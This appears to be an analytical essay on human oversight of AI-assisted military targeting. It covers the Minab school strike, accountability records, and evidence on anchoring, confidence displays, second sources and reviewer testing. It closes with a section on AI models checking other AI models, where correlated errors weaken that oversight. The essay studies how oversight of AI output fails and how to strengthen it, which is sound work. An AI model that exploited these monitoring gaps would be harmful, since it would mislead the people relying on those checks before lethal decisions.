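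Marta Bo, a legal researcher, takes a stricter view in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that feeding a targeting system outdated data would breach the duty to take precautions. The argument about data is useful because it covers the people who choose the data as well as the officer who approves the strike. The argument about intent or recklessness is harder to apply when many people each made one small error. Someone who failed to update a record in 2019 did not necessarily accept the risk of a strike in 2026, but the case is much stronger against an officer who dismissed a specific warning the day before.

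### What an approval record leaves out

Investigators trying to divide responsibility may begin with the record of who approved what. In the launcher example, the record might read "launcher confirmed, 02:14" and "strike approved, 02:41". The first entry would be the same whether the analyst had studied the video carefully or barely glanced at it. The second would not record whether the commander's screen showed the decoy warning or only a red symbol.

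AI adds further gaps for investigators. Developers may have since replaced the model, making its recommendation impossible to reproduce. A reviewer may have seen a score without knowing which images or database entries it was based on.

Kelly's bill would make the military keep records of targeting decisions, and other Senate proposals call for audit logs. According to Just Security, they give little guidance on what information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision made with AI. Bo suggests better decision logs, including audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter. This could stop someone from changing an entry after a strike, but an entry that records only the approval and its time would not show whether anyone had opened the video.

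## Which measures make human review more reliable?

The best-tested way to make analysts rely less on a machine is to have them record their own judgement before they see its output. People then accept fewer wrong outputs, but this also leads them to ignore good advice. The evidence for most other proposed measures comes from medicine, online experiments or research on how AI models fail, and very little comes from targeting.

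### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this measure with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

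The results are clearest for findings on which radiologists usually agree. For these, people who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) but less accurate when it was right (94 against 96). Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The wide search for launchers would meet that condition, since 96 percent of its alerts were false, but the missile depot, where 6 percent were false, would not. The differences are small compared with the study's margins of error, so the one-third threshold is very rough.

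People who have committed to an answer seldom change it. The radiologists who judged first changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, equivalent to about 5 percent of those on which it disagreed with them. Their certainty was probably one reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 participants adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 percent of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36 percent of the time when they were surest.

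Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice seems to add little time when nobody is in a hurry. Fogliato's two groups took a median of 152 and 139 seconds per image, a difference that could be due to chance. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 physicians in which cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 when the AI did. Neither this difference nor the one in overall scores was statistically significant. Under time pressure, however, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice first. Even one extra minute on each of the 418 alerts in the launcher example would add about seven hours of work a night. A centre could instead reserve answering first for a second reviewer of the 35 accepted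 vehicles.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on a person's judgement. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In 48 percent of a sample of these cases, its own list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen them. An analyst who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore withhold their own judgement until the model has answered.

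Centres can also require reviewers to state why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this significantly reduced overreliance, although people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Analysts on a long shift might respond by typing the same reason every time.

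### Confidence figures and explanations

Showing the AI's uncertainty is meant to help reviewers decide when to check more carefully. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that a confidence display helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations did not immediately change how much they relied on it. The display can help only if the confidence scores match how often the AI is right. In the launcher example, a score of 0.87 meant about a 10 percent chance that the AI was right, so showing the score would make a bad decision more likely.

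Explanations can increase misplaced trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical data, much as an analyst might see separate results from imagery and intercepts.

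| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 70% | 42% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 75% | 36% |
| No explanation | 70% | 40% |
| Written explanation | 75% | 38% |

The last difference, between 40 and 38 percent, could easily be due to chance, but explanations clearly did not help people catch mistakes. The separate verdicts made people catch fewer mistakes, but only when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign that the AI was right. Visible disagreement did not detectably change decisions.

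Participants who received both separate verdicts and explanations were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who received neither. They did better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. In a wide search where most alerts are false, agreeing with the AI more often would do harm.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that when people had first chosen wrongly and the AI was right, text explanations led 77 percent of those without AI experience to switch, but only 51 percent of those with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the output independently. "The wheel spacing fits a launcher" is therefore more useful to an analyst than a fluent paragraph about the enemy's habits,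 because the analyst can measure the wheel spacing in the picture.

### Age, origin and a separate second source

Showing the age and origin of every item helps analysts spot outdated records and circular reporting. Analysts can read a date in seconds if the software fills it in automatically. In *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), the British defence laboratory Dstl advises users to ask where data came from and why someone produced it. It also warns that analysts trust a system less, and work more slowly, when they cannot see how it reached an answer. This advice is based on interviews, observation and reading, and no experiment appears to have tested date labels on target records. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) offers indirect support. It describes research in which people relied less on an AI when checking it took less effort than doing the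 task themselves. A date that links to the original image should therefore help more than a date alone, because it makes checking easier.

The label should also show the date of the newest observation that supports the classification, rather than the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab school building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date could have made the false record look current.

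Requiring a second source addresses errors that reviewers share because they all looked at the same evidence. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, notes that a further review can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them. The two sources should have to trace back to different sensors or observers, to rule out circular reporting.

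Checking a second source may take a minute if another sensor has already covered the area, and much longer if someone has to move one there. A strict rule requiring a second source can also exclude real targets. In the launcher example, three of the 15 launchers that the reviewer accepted had no radio signal nearby, so requiring an intercept would have excluded them.

A second reviewer may check a colleague's judgement less strictly than a machine's, and does not count as a second source. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI as one from a radiologist. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. But if reviewers do defer more to colleagues, they are less likely to question a machine's label once an analyst has clicked "confirm" and it appears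 to be a human judgement. The record should therefore still show that a machine produced the label.

### Test cases and outcome records

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A fusion centre could test its reviewers in the same way, using images it has already identified of launchers and of lorries that look like them. The results would show which reviewers had stopped examining the images properly, which a record of approvals cannot show.

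Suppose a centre tests each analyst on ten known launchers and ten lookalikes per shift. At two minutes each, the 20 tests take 40 minutes. After ten shifts, an analyst who has wrongly accepted five of 100 lookalikes probably has a true error rate of roughly 2 to 11 percent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the independent reviewer in the earlier example, who had a 5 percent error rate, from the one swayed by the machine, who had a 20 percent rate. The software would have to remove each test automatically after the analyst answers, because a fake launcher left on a live map could lead to a strike.

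No published trial has tested the effect of telling analysts in a fusion centre when they were wrong, but there is evidence that people need this feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow consistently correct AI advisers 67 percent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 percent of the time. Without the answers, they followed the correct advisers 38 percent of the time and the wrong ones 48 percent, so they did not learn which advisers to trust. Analysts should therefore see the correct answer after each test case. Using test cases to punish them could backfire. For workload questionnaires, Dstl tells evaluators to reassure analysts that nobody is reviewing their performance.

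Logging the outcomes of real alerts gives developers known cases for correcting miscalibrated scores, though finding out an outcome may take another drone flight. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units share performance data with data scientists and appoint an officer to document the system's flaws and users' mistakes. Dstl is less optimistic about measuring success, because in military cases often nobody knows what the right choice was.

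A log of strikes alone would also be biased, because it would omit launchers that analysts wrongly rejected. In the launcher example, the reviewer rejected 383 alerts, three of which were launchers. Following up a random 50 of the rejected alerts each night would find a missed launcher only about every two or three nights, so collecting enough cases to recalibrate the scores could take months.

### Limits on workload, and training

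Limiting the number of targets per reviewer addresses hurried approval, but it requires resources, mainly staff. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also gives a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in the Iran war. At half an hour of one reviewer's time per target, reviewing them all would take about 6,500 hours. Fourteen reviewers on 12-hour shifts could handle the war's average daily number of targets, though the first day's 1,000 targets would have required about 42. A large military could manage these numbers, but the reviewers would need the right skills, and reviewing targets that were rejected would take additional time.

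No experiment on such limits in targeting appears to exist. CSET names workload and time constraints as influences on automation bias but did not examine them in its 2024 study. A minimum time per target would not be enough by itself. Mishra's participants had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds and still accepted about 61 percent of the wrong advice.

Training analysts on the system's known errors addresses misplaced trust before a shift begins, so it takes no time during an urgent case. The order of examples may matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced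 readers, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. A course that shows only the system's successes could likewise lead analysts to accept its errors.

Training has not always prevented fatal errors by military crews using automated systems. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. CSET reports that critics blamed training built on "rote drills", and that in some of the Patriot incidents that year a person had confirmed the system's wrong identification. Training people to be sceptical has also failed. The US Navy teaches Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. In 1988 the system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian and climbing, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

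CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and repeated certification for their units. Repetition matters because developers keep retraining the models. An analyst who has learned that one version of a detector fails in snow may not know where the next version fails.

### When an AI checks another AI

A second AI could check each proposed target for signs of civilian use, such as a play area, a separate entrance or a school website. Maven gained a similar function after the Minab strike. The check takes little of a reviewer's time unless it flags a target, but it is less useful if the second AI makes the same mistakes as the first.

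Suppose two systems each miss 20 percent of civilian sites. If p is this miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the chance that both miss a given site is p² + r × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Civilian sites both systems miss, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.77 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 |

The two middle values come from studies of language models, so they only illustrate what is possible with images. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.25 among 15 models judging whether claims were true. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among models from three leading companies on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

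Using a checking model from a different developer should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But it also found more shared errors among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

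The evidence given to a checker matters at least as much as who made the checker. At Minab, a checker that saw only recent images and public maps could have found the school, but one that relied on the target database would have repeated the database's error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. A checker given both the new images and the database's old label may also repeat the label, as Everett's model repeated the physicians' diagnoses. The checker should therefore classify the building before it sees the label.

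Two systems that use separate evidence can still make the same error. For example, if a new school has no website and looks like a barracks from above, both systems may miss it.

A centre with several checkers should send a target to a person whenever any of them objects, rather than let them vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though not always the same one. Acting on any objection would let a correct minority trigger a review, but it would also cause more false alarms.

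A "no civilian use found" message could make reviewers less careful, because participants in Mishra's study treated agreement as proof. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict. Seeing a conflict did not change participants' decisions, so an objection should also hold up the nomination until someone has opened the evidence.

### A launcher that will leave in ten minutes

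Suppose software first flags a launcher at 02:40 and staff expect it to leave at 02:50. The lawyer, commander and aircrew need four minutes in total, and the weapon takes two minutes to arrive. That leaves the analyst four minutes for review. All the times in this example are invented.

| Check during the alert | Time | What staff must have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the image with the label hidden | 45 seconds | Trained and tested the analyst, and kept the queue short |
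| Compare that judgement with the label and score | 15 seconds | Calibrated the detector on similar terrain |
| Look for a radio signal from a separate receiver | 60 seconds | Placed a receiver that covers the valley |
| Read the age and origin of records on nearby buildings | 30 seconds | Updated those records |
| Read the AI checker's results for the same buildings | 30 seconds | Run the checker on recent images and resolved its objections |
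| Tell the commander the probability and the main doubts | 30 seconds | Agreed what happens if a check is missing |

These checks take three and a half minutes. A second drone eight minutes away would arrive too late, and so would the result of a half-hour check on a flagged building. If the analyst finds at 02:42 that the record of a house beside the launcher is seven years old, the only practical choices are to look at the current video, report the doubt or let the launcher go.

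The radio check helps the most. In the earlier example, a signal raises the chance that an accepted vehicle is a launcher from about 43 to about 94 percent. If a receiver was operating in the area and picked up nothing, the chance falls to about 14 percent, because four in five launchers have a signal nearby. If there was no receiver in the area, the lack of a signal is not evidence either way, and the commander has to decide with the chance still at about 43 percent.
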